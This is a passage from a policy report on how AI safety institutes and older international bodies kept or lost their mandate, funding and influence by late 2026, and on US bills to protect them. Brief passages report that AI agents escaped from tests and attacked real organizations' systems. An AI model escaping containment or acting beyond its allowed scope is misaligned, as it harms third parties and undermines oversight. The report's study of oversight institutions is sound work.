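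Most of these threats concerned digital taxes and two other EU laws, one covering online platforms and the other competition in digital markets. The most recent clash came in July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the competition law. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. There is less public evidence of American pressure over the AI Act itself.

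In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a senior EU official had described talks with the Trump administration about adjusting the AI Act. Later that month the European Commission proposed to amend it. The talks could have influenced the proposal, but European companies and some governments also wanted a delay, so the Commission had reasons to act without American pressure.

### What the digital omnibus changed

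The Commission proposed its "Digital Omnibus on AI" on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a law that amends several others, and this is one of ten the Commission has proposed since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence, according to the Council of the EU. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. National governments adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July.

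The main changes to the timetable were these:

| Duty or power | Original start | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale; unchanged for new ones |
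| Existing bans, such as the one on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that the omnibus did not suspend any duty that already applied. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over such images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

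Some duties were weakened as well as delayed. Companies once had to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support such learning. The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the grounds for classifying AI as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the component's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, and the provider determines that purpose. Software that only assists users or improves performance does not qualify.

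The Office itself gained powers. Guidance on complaints from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that the Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. If a company makes both a model and a chatbot that runs on it, the Office can supervise both.

### Relief for business or a reward for lobbying

Companies had a reasonable case for delaying the high-risk rules. The Act states general aims, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard can presume it complies with the law. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish these standards in 2025 but did not, so a maker of hospital software would have had to guess what the law required and risk a fine if it guessed wrong. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on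 AI* reports that companies worried about the lack of standards and guidance.

Many governments weren't ready either. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for the Act, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai. A company with a question about its hiring software might not have known whom to ask.

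The competitiveness argument is weaker. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank whose 2024 report shaped the EU's economic debate, called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. Compliance costs money, but Europe also has less investment capital and computing power than the United States, and nobody has shown how much of its lag comes from the AI Act, which had barely begun to apply when Draghi spoke.

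Opponents replied that the omnibus rewarded the companies that had lobbied hardest. Before the proposal appeared, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions warned of a historic rollback of digital rights, though they were also objecting to planned changes in privacy law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. A delay also penalizes companies that prepared on time, and it leaves people who apply for jobs or loans with less protection for another 16 months. If companies learn that the law will be postponed when standards are late, they have less reason to help finish the next standard.

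The results fit the practical explanation better than the lobbying one, though not completely. The companies' letter asked for a two-year delay for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which lacked standards, by 16 months or a year, but did not delay those for general-purpose models, which already had a code of practice. Missing standards can't explain the narrower definition of a safety component or the softer duty to train staff, so lobbying probably had more effect on those changes.

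Legislators also pushed back on parts of the Commission's plan. They gave existing systems until December 2026 to mark AI-generated content, two months earlier than the Commission had wanted, and they weakened companies' training duty rather than removing it as the Commission had proposed. But they were more lenient on high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed latest start dates for those rules, with an earlier start if the standards were ready. The final law uses the latest dates even if the standards are ready sooner.

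### What the law could and couldn't prevent

In Washington, Lutnick could rename the US institute with an announcement, and other officials could stop most of its reports with an instruction. But to postpone the high-risk rules, the Commission needed a majority in Parliament and the agreement of national governments, a process that took eight months. The omnibus took effect six days before the original deadline. If legislators had missed that deadline, the high-risk duties would have begun as planned.

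This procedure gave opponents time to organize and forced supporters to defend each change in public. It also protected the Office's main power, because nobody in the Commission could quietly move the start of enforcement from 2 August. But it could not prevent the delay of a duty that most legislators were willing to postpone, and eight months is quick for EU legislation.

The Act also doesn't guarantee the Office enough staff. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 people in six teams, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The British institute, which has no enforcement role, has more technical specialists than those two teams combined have staff. The Commission proposed 38 extra posts for the Office's new tasks, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the added work has already begun.

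The Act allows the Commission to request information, evaluate models and impose fines but doesn't require it to, so a cautious Commission could rely on informal letters for years without breaking the law. The Office has at least made it easier for people outside it to supply evidence. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a confidential channel for employees, contractors and others who work with AI companies, which opened in November 2025. A separate form lets anyone complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, but a complaint doesn't oblige the Commission to open a case.

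### The Office's position in December 2026

The AI Office has the most secure position of the three government testing bodies. A hostile commissioner could break up the unit, but removing the powers it exercises would take a new law.

The AI Office has kept the powers that matter most for AI safety, and the omnibus expanded its mandate. The AI Act was weakened mainly in its high-risk rules, which national authorities will enforce in most cases.

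The AI Office's capacity is growing from a low base. In 2024 critics complained that the Office had no chief scientist. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Touzet suggested that the Office should concentrate its small staff on the few companies that build the most capable models. This seems right, although the Office has already spent some staff time questioning more than 30 companies about copyright.

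The AI Office's influence is still mostly potential. The largest developers signed the code and answer the Office's questions, but no company is publicly known to have changed or withdrawn a model on its orders. If the Commission opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, the commissioners who decide on any fine will also have to deal with Trump's response to it.

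## What separates the bodies that lasted from those that did not

Legal protection explains only part of how these bodies have fared. Unlike the EU AI Office, the British institute is not backed by a law, but it has more technical staff and a longer record of finding faults in models before their release.

None of the six bodies has closed, so the question is why some kept their mandate, capacity and influence while others lost much of them. The table shows their positions in December 2026. It counts allies only if they gave up something, such as money or freedom of action, because a statement of support requires no sacrifice. Some entries are judgement calls, especially those on usefulness.

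| Body | Legal basis | Spread of funding | Single-actor veto points | Substitute arrangement | Allies who paid a cost | Use to its opponents | Leadership response | Outcome on the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Treaty | Many members and donors; the US gave 15.6% | None; a member can withdraw only its own support | None ready | Members raised their dues twice | Outbreak warnings | Began funding reform in 2021; later cut staff | Exists; mandate intact; capacity down; little influence in Washington |
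| WTO appeals function | Treaty | Many members; the US owes about 11% | Any member can block a judge | Interim arrangement with 62 members | Those members accept rulings against themselves | Low | Director-General stayed neutral | Exists; mandate intact; no capacity; some influence through old rulings |
| ICC | Treaty | 125 members; nothing from the US | None inside the court; a bank or supplier can cut it off | None ready | Few so far | Cases against US rivals | Paid salaries early; changed software | Exists; mandate intact; capacity falling; influence depends on the suspect |
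| US institute | Ministerial decision | One government | Commerce Secretary, White House, each developer | Security agencies, for hacking tests | None; supporters wrote letters | Tests of Chinese models | Directors left within days or months | Exists; mandate wide on paper; capacity and influence down |
| UK institute | Ministerial decision | One government | Ministers, each developer, White House | Partial, through foreign partners | The government added £120 million | No strong opponent at home yet | Dropped work on bias; disclosed its own accident | Exists; mandate narrower; capacity and influence up |
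| EU AI Office | EU law | EU budget | The Commission can slow enforcement | National authorities, for some duties | Untested | Clearer rules for companies | Started with informal requests | Exists; mandate wider; capacity small but growing; influence mostly potential |

### Legal basis and money

Mandates were harder to change when they were set by treaty or legislation. The WHO, the Appellate Body and the ICC kept theirs because no single government could rewrite a treaty, and the EU needed eight months and a vote in Parliament to amend the AI Act. In Washington and London, a minister changed the AI safety institute's name and priorities with an announcement.

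Legal position is a poor guide to capacity. The Appellate Body has one of the strongest legal positions in the table, but it has no judges. The best test is to compare the institutes that the American and British governments announced in November 2023. Neither has a statute, and both test the same companies' models by consent. The British institute has gained money and influence, while the American one has lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. Since their legal positions are similar, the difference probably comes from what each government wanted. A statute might have slowed the changes at the American institute, but the British institute has done well without one.

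Funding followed the same pattern. In October 2026 the British government pledged an extra £120 million for its institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about sixteen times what Congress gives the American institute in a year, though the British money may cover several years.

Funding from many sources helps a body withstand the loss of a donor but protects it from little else. The WHO depended on American money and had to cut its budget when that money stopped. The ICC received no American money, so the US government targeted its banks and software suppliers instead. Each of the two AI institutes is funded by a single government, and so far that has hurt only the American one.

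### Who can say no

Veto points match the loss of capacity better than any other factor in the table. The WHO and the WTO are the clearest comparison because both rest on treaties, have nearly worldwide membership and came under attack from the same American administrations. The United States could withdraw only its own money and staff from the WHO, which expected to lose about a quarter of its workforce. But it could block every appointment of a judge to the WTO's appeals court, which eventually had none left.

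A foreign government turned out to be able to block the British institute's access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model.

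The administration later dropped the request, according to a British newspaper report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. British ministers had been lobbying for access, which may have helped. The episode shows that a request to two companies was enough to stop the institute's most important work, without anyone discrediting its science or cutting its budget.

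### Substitutes, allies and usefulness

A substitute arrangement can save a function without saving the body that performed it. The WTO's interim arrangement lets 62 members appeal against one another while the official court stays empty. In Washington, the substitute weakened the US institute, because the NSA and other agencies took over the classified hacking tests. Outside partners have also helped the institute keep some work in public view. In October 2026, the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks from a partnership with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

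Allies' willingness to pay tracks capacity fairly well. WHO members agreed to higher dues, and the agency shrank but kept working. The ICC's European supporters have not used the blocking statute, and its position is getting worse. The US institute had admirers in both parties and in the companies it tests, but writing a letter cost them very little. The WTO is the exception. Its members gave up the freedom to ignore rulings, and still could not restore the court, because no sacrifice of theirs removes the American veto. (The British case is weak evidence here, since the ally who paid is also the institute's owner.)

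Being useful to an opponent was not good protection in these cases. The United States left the WHO even though it benefits from early warnings of outbreaks. Biden welcomed the ICC's warrant for Putin, but his successor sanctioned the court.

The US institute may even have suffered from being useful. NIST (2025) expected it to become industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and within about a year the Treasury, the NSA and two White House offices all wanted part of that job. Its usefulness may also have partly protected some of its work. In July 2026, after officials had told the institute to pause its reports, it still released two on Chinese models, though none on new American ones. But even the work on Chinese models was not fully protected, because the institute had stopped publishing findings on their propaganda and censorship, as Khanna (2026) complained the next month.

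The leaders who did best had prepared early. The WHO's members began to reform its funding four years before the second American withdrawal, and the ICC paid its staff in advance and looked for new suppliers before the United States sanctioned the whole court. The WTO's Director-General stayed neutral while the seats on its Appellate Body emptied. But it is hard to say how much the leaders mattered, because the WTO, unlike the WHO and the ICC, could not act without American agreement.

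### Losing an argument and losing control

A body needs different defences against a campaign to undermine its legitimacy, which has to persuade someone, and against a government that already controls it and can restrict it without persuading anyone.

In 2025, Lutnick attacked the US institute's legitimacy by accusing it of censorship. The officials who imposed restrictions on it in 2026 did not need outsiders to agree with them, so the institute's good reputation did not help.

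A body can defend itself against a campaign by publishing reassuring results as well as alarming ones and admitting its mistakes quickly. It can also drop contentious work that matters little to its purpose, as the British institute did with bias. But these steps don't protect it from a minister who respects it and wants it to keep quiet. It also needs rules the minister cannot waive, or someone outside the ministry who can demand answers, such as a legislature.

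Treaty bodies are better protected from political control. The United States can leave the WHO short of money and intimidate the ICC's suppliers, but it cannot edit a WHO report or appoint the ICC's prosecutor. The EU AI Office is more exposed because it is part of the European Commission.

The defences can also weaken each other. An institute that works closely with ministers is more likely to get money and attention, but those ministers then have more reason to care which findings it publishes.

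### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The largest difference between the AI institutes and the older bodies is who owns them. When the United States left the WHO, 193 other members could carry on. The US and UK institutes each belong to a single government, so they have no fellow members to rescue them. For example, no foreign government can reappoint an American director or restore a deleted web page.

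The lesson about substitutes still partly applies, because another country can continue the work. Americans can read British tests of American models. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If the British institute closed, they could still use the software, but they would not have the institute's access to unreleased models.

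Size also matters. The WHO lost more than 2,500 workers and still ran an emergency response to Ebola, while the US institute would lose much of its leadership if three people moved to the White House. Keeping a few experts may therefore matter more for an AI institute than the total headcount that the large studies measure. Those studies compared international organizations, so their dividing line of 50 staff is of little use for judging a team inside a ministry. Small institutes do have the advantage of being cheap enough for a single determined government to fund.

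AI safety institutes depend on private companies for access to the models they examine, and none of the older bodies has this kind of dependence. The closest parallel is the WHO in January 2020, when it relied on China for information about the outbreak and publicly praised China's openness. An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a similar reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The lesson about dependence therefore applies more strongly to AI, especially because a company that dislikes a finding also has sales to protect.

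An institute without access to closed models could still test open-weight ones, as anyone can. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Testing open-weight models would therefore show roughly what the best models could do half a year ago. That would be useful for planning defences, but it would come too late to warn a developer before a release, and it would not test the safeguards on closed models.

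The last difference is the evidence of harm. ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Everyone knows what a car crash does, so few people call the agency alarmist. If an AI safety institute warns that a model could help someone make a virus and no attack follows, critics will call the warning false and supporters will say the warning worked. The WHO faces the same problem at the start of an outbreak, but it usually becomes clear within months whether its warning was right.

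Visible harm seems to increase the demand for safety work, but it doesn't determine who gets to do the work. In 2026 AI agents escaped from tests and broke into the systems of real organizations. Britain responded by giving its institute more money, while Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. There was a similar pattern in the older cases, where a pandemic did not stop the WHO's largest donor from leaving.

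### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science for more than two decades, is a closer precedent for the AI institutes than any treaty body because it too was a small group of experts inside one government. Congress closed it even though it had a statute and a board with equal numbers from each party.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. The office produced about 750 reports and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Committee chairs or the board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The reports described a technology's likely effects and Congress's options, without recommending one. By 1995 the office had a budget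 of $21.97 million and 190 employees, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995).

Its critics made three main charges. They said it was slow, and it often was, since a full study took 18 months to two years and sometimes arrived after the decision it was meant to inform. They also said it duplicated other agencies' work, and some Republicans said it was biased towards Democrats, who controlled at least one house of Congress throughout the agency's working life.

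The charge of bias centred on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a paper in which it accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan, but praised the office's quality controls. Government experts disputed the technical accuracy of the office's study, and three analysts whom the office's director had chosen defended it. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a former congressman, later said the office had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. This is much like the AI institutes' problem, because the dispute was about a system nobody had built.

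The office's past made it harder to defend. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written during the debate over the closure, notes that critics had raised very similar concerns before the office existed, and that its early answers limited what it could say in 1995. The office had promised to serve Congress and avoid recommendations, so it presumably had few outside supporters to call on. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* says that Russell Peterson, an early director and former Republican governor, had tried to win it more autonomy by drawing up its own list of priorities. That fitted badly with its job of serving committees.

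Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and looked for savings. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, acknowledged the "invaluable service" of the Office of Technology Assessment but said that other agencies could do the same work. Supporters offered a compromise that would have cut 50 jobs, reduced the budget to $15 million and moved the rest of the office into the Congressional Research Service. The service's own accounts conflict on whether the House passed this plan. The Senate committee opposed the merger, and the final law provided only $3.6 million, to close the office.

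Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, described the Office of Technology Assessment as widely praised for its impartiality but little known to the public. Former congressman Robert Filner said in the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* that the agency "didn't have much political support".

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still has a legal basis and a mandate, but it has had no staff for three decades. The statute could not force Congress to provide any money, so the annual budget vote was enough to shut the office down.

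Members have tried repeatedly to bring the office back:

| Year | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill to authorize $20 million a year, with 87 cosponsors | No action beyond a subcommittee |
| 2016 | House amendment for $2.5 million | Lost by 179 votes to 223 |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House's spending bill | Absent from the final law |
| 2025 | Request for $6 million from 34 House members | Office still unfunded |

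The sums were tiny by Congress's standards, so cost can't be the main reason for these failures. One reason was that members who opposed a revival could say somebody was already doing the job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002. It had published only 16 assessments by April 2020, whereas the old office had issued about 50 publications a year.

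Suspicion of bias was another reason the office was not revived. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* argued in 2004 that Republicans opposed a revival mainly because they believed the old office had passed off liberal ideas as science. The accusation may therefore have done more to keep the office closed than to close it. Failed attempts at revival also discouraged later ones. An expert panel that reviewed Congress's scientific advice in 2019 did not recommend a revival, and one member explained that after 25 years without one, he doubted that the support would last.

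The substitute has since come under attack as well. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* (Duffany, 2025) reports that in 2025 a House committee backed a 49% cut to the GAO's budget, partly to curb its "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Congress does not seem to have enacted that cut, but Roll Call reports that the committee approved a 25% cut on a party-line vote in May 2026. The dispute was mostly about the GAO's investigations of the administration's spending, but it also put the agency's technology work at risk.

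The charge of duplication is the most worrying part of this history for the US institute. Several security agencies now test AI models too, so a future committee chair could praise the institute and then cut it as redundant, as Packard did with the old office. Unlike that office, the institute has allies in the companies whose models it tests, and those companies have lobbyists.

### What six cases cannot establish

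The table has seven possible explanations and only six bodies, which is too few to separate all the explanations. Veto points fit the outcomes best, but another set of bodies might give a different answer. The matched pairs are better evidence, though the matches are imperfect. Most of the leading developers are American, so there was more to fight over in Washington than in London. That alone could explain some of the difference between the two institutes.

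All six bodies still exist, so we cannot learn from them what causes one to close. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment helps a little, but it is only one case, and a well-known one.

The United States was also the main attacker in nearly every case, and the cases influence one another. The same White House restricted the American institute and interrupted the British institute's access to models. A change in US policy could therefore improve the outcomes in several rows of the table at once, and it would look as though several defences had worked.

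The AI bodies' outcomes are also provisional. The British institute has not faced a hostile prime minister, and the EU AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months. The WHO seemed to have survived American hostility in early 2021, after Biden cancelled the first withdrawal, but four years later the United States was leaving again.

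## Proposals to protect AI safety institutes, tested against the cases

Most proposals to protect AI safety institutes concern the American one, which has lost the most. They would write the institute into law, move it, put scientists outside the government, bring in private auditors, or give officials power over the companies. The bill that got furthest in 2026 would make it hard to abolish the institute, which no senior official was publicly proposing to do, but would still let officials silence it.

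### Writing the US institute into law

The US institute exists because the Commerce Department decided to have one. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the department to keep it within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Unless both chambers pass Obernolte's bill before this Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

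The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte thinks the institute probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule stops a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Authorization also doesn't provide the money, which Congress votes on each year. Congress has left the Office of Technology Assessment's statute in place for three decades without funding the office.

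The bill would have prevented part of what happened to the institute. A Commerce Secretary could no longer rename or close it by announcement. The director would get a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The institute could run classified tests, though the bill doesn't reserve that work for it.

The bill would have the Secretary appoint the director for no fixed term and sets no limits on removal, so the White House could still have forced out Collin Burns after four days. It lets the director publish evaluations but doesn't require it, and anything a developer hands over stays secret unless the developer agrees to release it. The June 2026 pause on reports would have been legal under this bill. The law would also expire after five years, so opponents could end it by blocking a renewal.

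Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have given the institute $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override made it harmful on balance. Most Democrats also disliked the override, and the sponsors turned to smaller bills. The extra money would have paid for staff and computers but not made the institute much more independent, since the Commerce Secretary would still have appointed its director, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes.

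### Moving it out of NIST

The Great American AI Act would have taken the institute out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act only allows the Secretary to study such a move. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered putting it in the Energy, State or Defense departments instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which a worrying test result can hinder.

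The Department of Energy has the best claim to house an AI safety institute because it has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed putting a compulsory testing programme there, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

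Moving the institute to the Energy Department might have helped in the contest between agencies, because officials would have had less reason to bypass a department that already does classified work. It would not have saved Burns, because the president controls the Energy Department as fully as he controls Commerce. The institute could also lose staff and the benefit of NIST's reputation for neutral measurement.

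### A laboratory at arm's length

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, would put the scientists outside the civil service. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, which the government pays for but a university or nonprofit company runs. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, NASA sets the broad goals and the California Institute of Technology manages the laboratory.

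The laboratory's main attraction is pay, because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. A small version, with a few dozen researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a guide to the cost of a full one, the Federation cites a software centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The laboratory is still only a think tank's proposal, and recent centres took about 18 months to set up.

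A laboratory like this would have defended well against two of the events of 2026. The White House couldn't have dismissed its director directly or reassigned three senior scientists to its own offices, because the operator would have been their employer. It might not have prevented the publishing halt. The Federation presents the freedom to publish as a way to attract researchers, but the Commerce Department would write the contract. If the contract required officials to approve reports, they could hold them back as they did at the institute.

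The laboratory would also depend on Congress for annual funding and, unless the law changed, on developers for access to models. The memo acknowledges other problems with such centres. After complaints about how the Energy Department managed its laboratories, the department tightened its oversight, and critics then complained of micromanagement. Officials who can't fire a laboratory's scientists can still burden them with demands for progress reports.

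### Licensed private auditors

Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the government would license to judge whether a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would require a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire one. The organization could inspect unredacted records at any time, and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

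The developer would choose its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors were independent of the industry. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom and supports the bill, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". That claim is hard to reconcile with the broad immunity from lawsuits that PolicyRisk (2026) found in the bill. People could sue an auditor only if its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury.

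There are also hardly any private assessors to license. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the assessments first and gradually hand them over to private assessors if a healthy market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that with only about five frontier labs to assess, government assessors could be faster as well as more independent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

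Auditors would have reduced the effect of the publishing halt but not prevented it. The July bill would require large developers to publish a redacted compliance audit each year and a transparency report with each new model, so Americans would still have had some published information about American models. But a compliance audit mainly shows whether a company followed its own plan. It doesn't show how the company's model compares with a rival's on the same test, which an institute can measure. The auditors would also give Congress one more reason to cut the institute as redundant.

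### The frontier AI bills of late 2026

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three bills to regulate frontier AI. None has passed.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan; Obernolte co-led the July version but is not formally on the revision | Licensed auditors | Emergency orders against dangerous models | July version in committee; Trahan has since revised it |
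| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, power to block a release, limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce the institutes' dependence on company goodwill. Developers would have to let government evaluators test models before using them internally or releasing them. The institute could also limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would start only after 18 months. Mandatory testing also requires enough testers, and the Institute for Security and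 Technology warns that such a rule "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

The FRONTIER Act would have made a difference to the June action against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court, and Congress would receive every order. No federal official could use any other process to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The bill wouldn't necessarily have blocked the administration's export controls, though, because the administration could still have said they served another purpose.

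The same bill might have made the institute's position in Washington worse. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, to write rules and license auditors. The earlier draft would have had the institute decide what level of risk was acceptable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office". If that is right, the institute would have to share scarce testers with one more agency.

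Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn current practice into law. The administration has already delayed one model and forced others offline, which the Center for American Progress calls "a de facto licensing regime". Under a formal system, companies would at least know which rules apply. None of these bills would have protected the British institute in September, when the White House asked American companies to withhold their models from it.

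Democrats will control both chambers in January, which gives new versions a better chance of passing. Those bills would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### The events of 2026 with three protections added

Suppose Congress had passed a stronger law before April 2026. The law would have given the institute's director a five-year term that could be cut short only for misconduct, and provided five years of funding up front. It would also have required the institute to publish a summary of every evaluation within 60 days or tell Congress in writing why it would not.

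A fixed term with removal only for misconduct would have kept Burns in his job in April, because the White House wanted him out for having worked at Anthropic, which isn't misconduct. A fixed term alone would not have protected him. Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term. Burns would have needed the misconduct rule, and it might not survive in court. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, though Congress may have more room to protect an official whom a cabinet secretary appoints. The White House would also vet the next candidate much more carefully.

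**May.** If Burns had stayed, Chris Fall would not have taken the job. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI might have hesitated to give their models to a former Anthropic researcher, so Burns would have had to stay out of decisions about Anthropic. The Commerce Department would still have deleted the web page about the agreements, because the law covers evaluations but not contracts.

In the June case, the executive order would still send the classified hacking tests to other agencies. A larger, secure budget would help the institute argue that it could do them, but the institute couldn't insist. Bessent, Wiles and Sacks would still settle the dispute over Mythos through personal access to the president. The law would matter most for the instruction to stop publishing. Officials could withhold a report on an American model only by giving Congress a reason, and members would know that the report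 existed. The propaganda findings on Chinese models would also be published, since they reveal nothing about hacking.

Under the proposed law, Fall would not have been director in July, so he could not have resigned. Even if he had been, a fixed term would not have kept him in the job, because a director can still resign. The law would also need a deadline for naming a successor. Without one, the head of NIST could still run the institute as acting director for months.

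In October, the White House still offers three senior officials jobs closer to power, and they can accept. The institute has money to replace them, but its salaries may be too low to attract anyone from a lab.

In the November case, the informal reports to a White House office continue, but a summary of the same findings must appear within 60 days. That would make a bad result harder to hide.

Advance funding changes the least, because nobody tried to cut the institute's budget in 2026. It would matter far more against a Congress like that of 1995. The duty to publish changes the most but has the largest side effect. Testing is voluntary, so a company that disliked the duty could stop supplying models. The rule would work best with a legal right of access, but that would be much harder to get through Congress than a bill with a 29–0 vote.

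### What an institute can do without Congress

Some protections need no new law. An institute can publish its methods and mistakes, as the British did when their agents attacked real organizations. Full disclosure would let developers train for the test, so it makes sense to release old test questions and keep current ones secret. Publishing helps against a charge of incompetence or cover-up, but it wouldn't have stopped the American officials, who never claimed the tests were bad.

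The institute could also keep a public register of its funding, its evaluators' past employers and any shares they hold. Epoch's trouble over FrontierMath came from hiding a payment, and a register would have avoided it. The institute could go further and restrict moves between labs and government. For example, an evaluator might have to stay away from a former employer's models for two years, and wait a year before joining a company whose models they had tested. These rules would answer much of the complaint about a small circle of friends. They would also put off some of the few people who can do the work, so the waiting periods should be short enough that the institute can still fill its posts.

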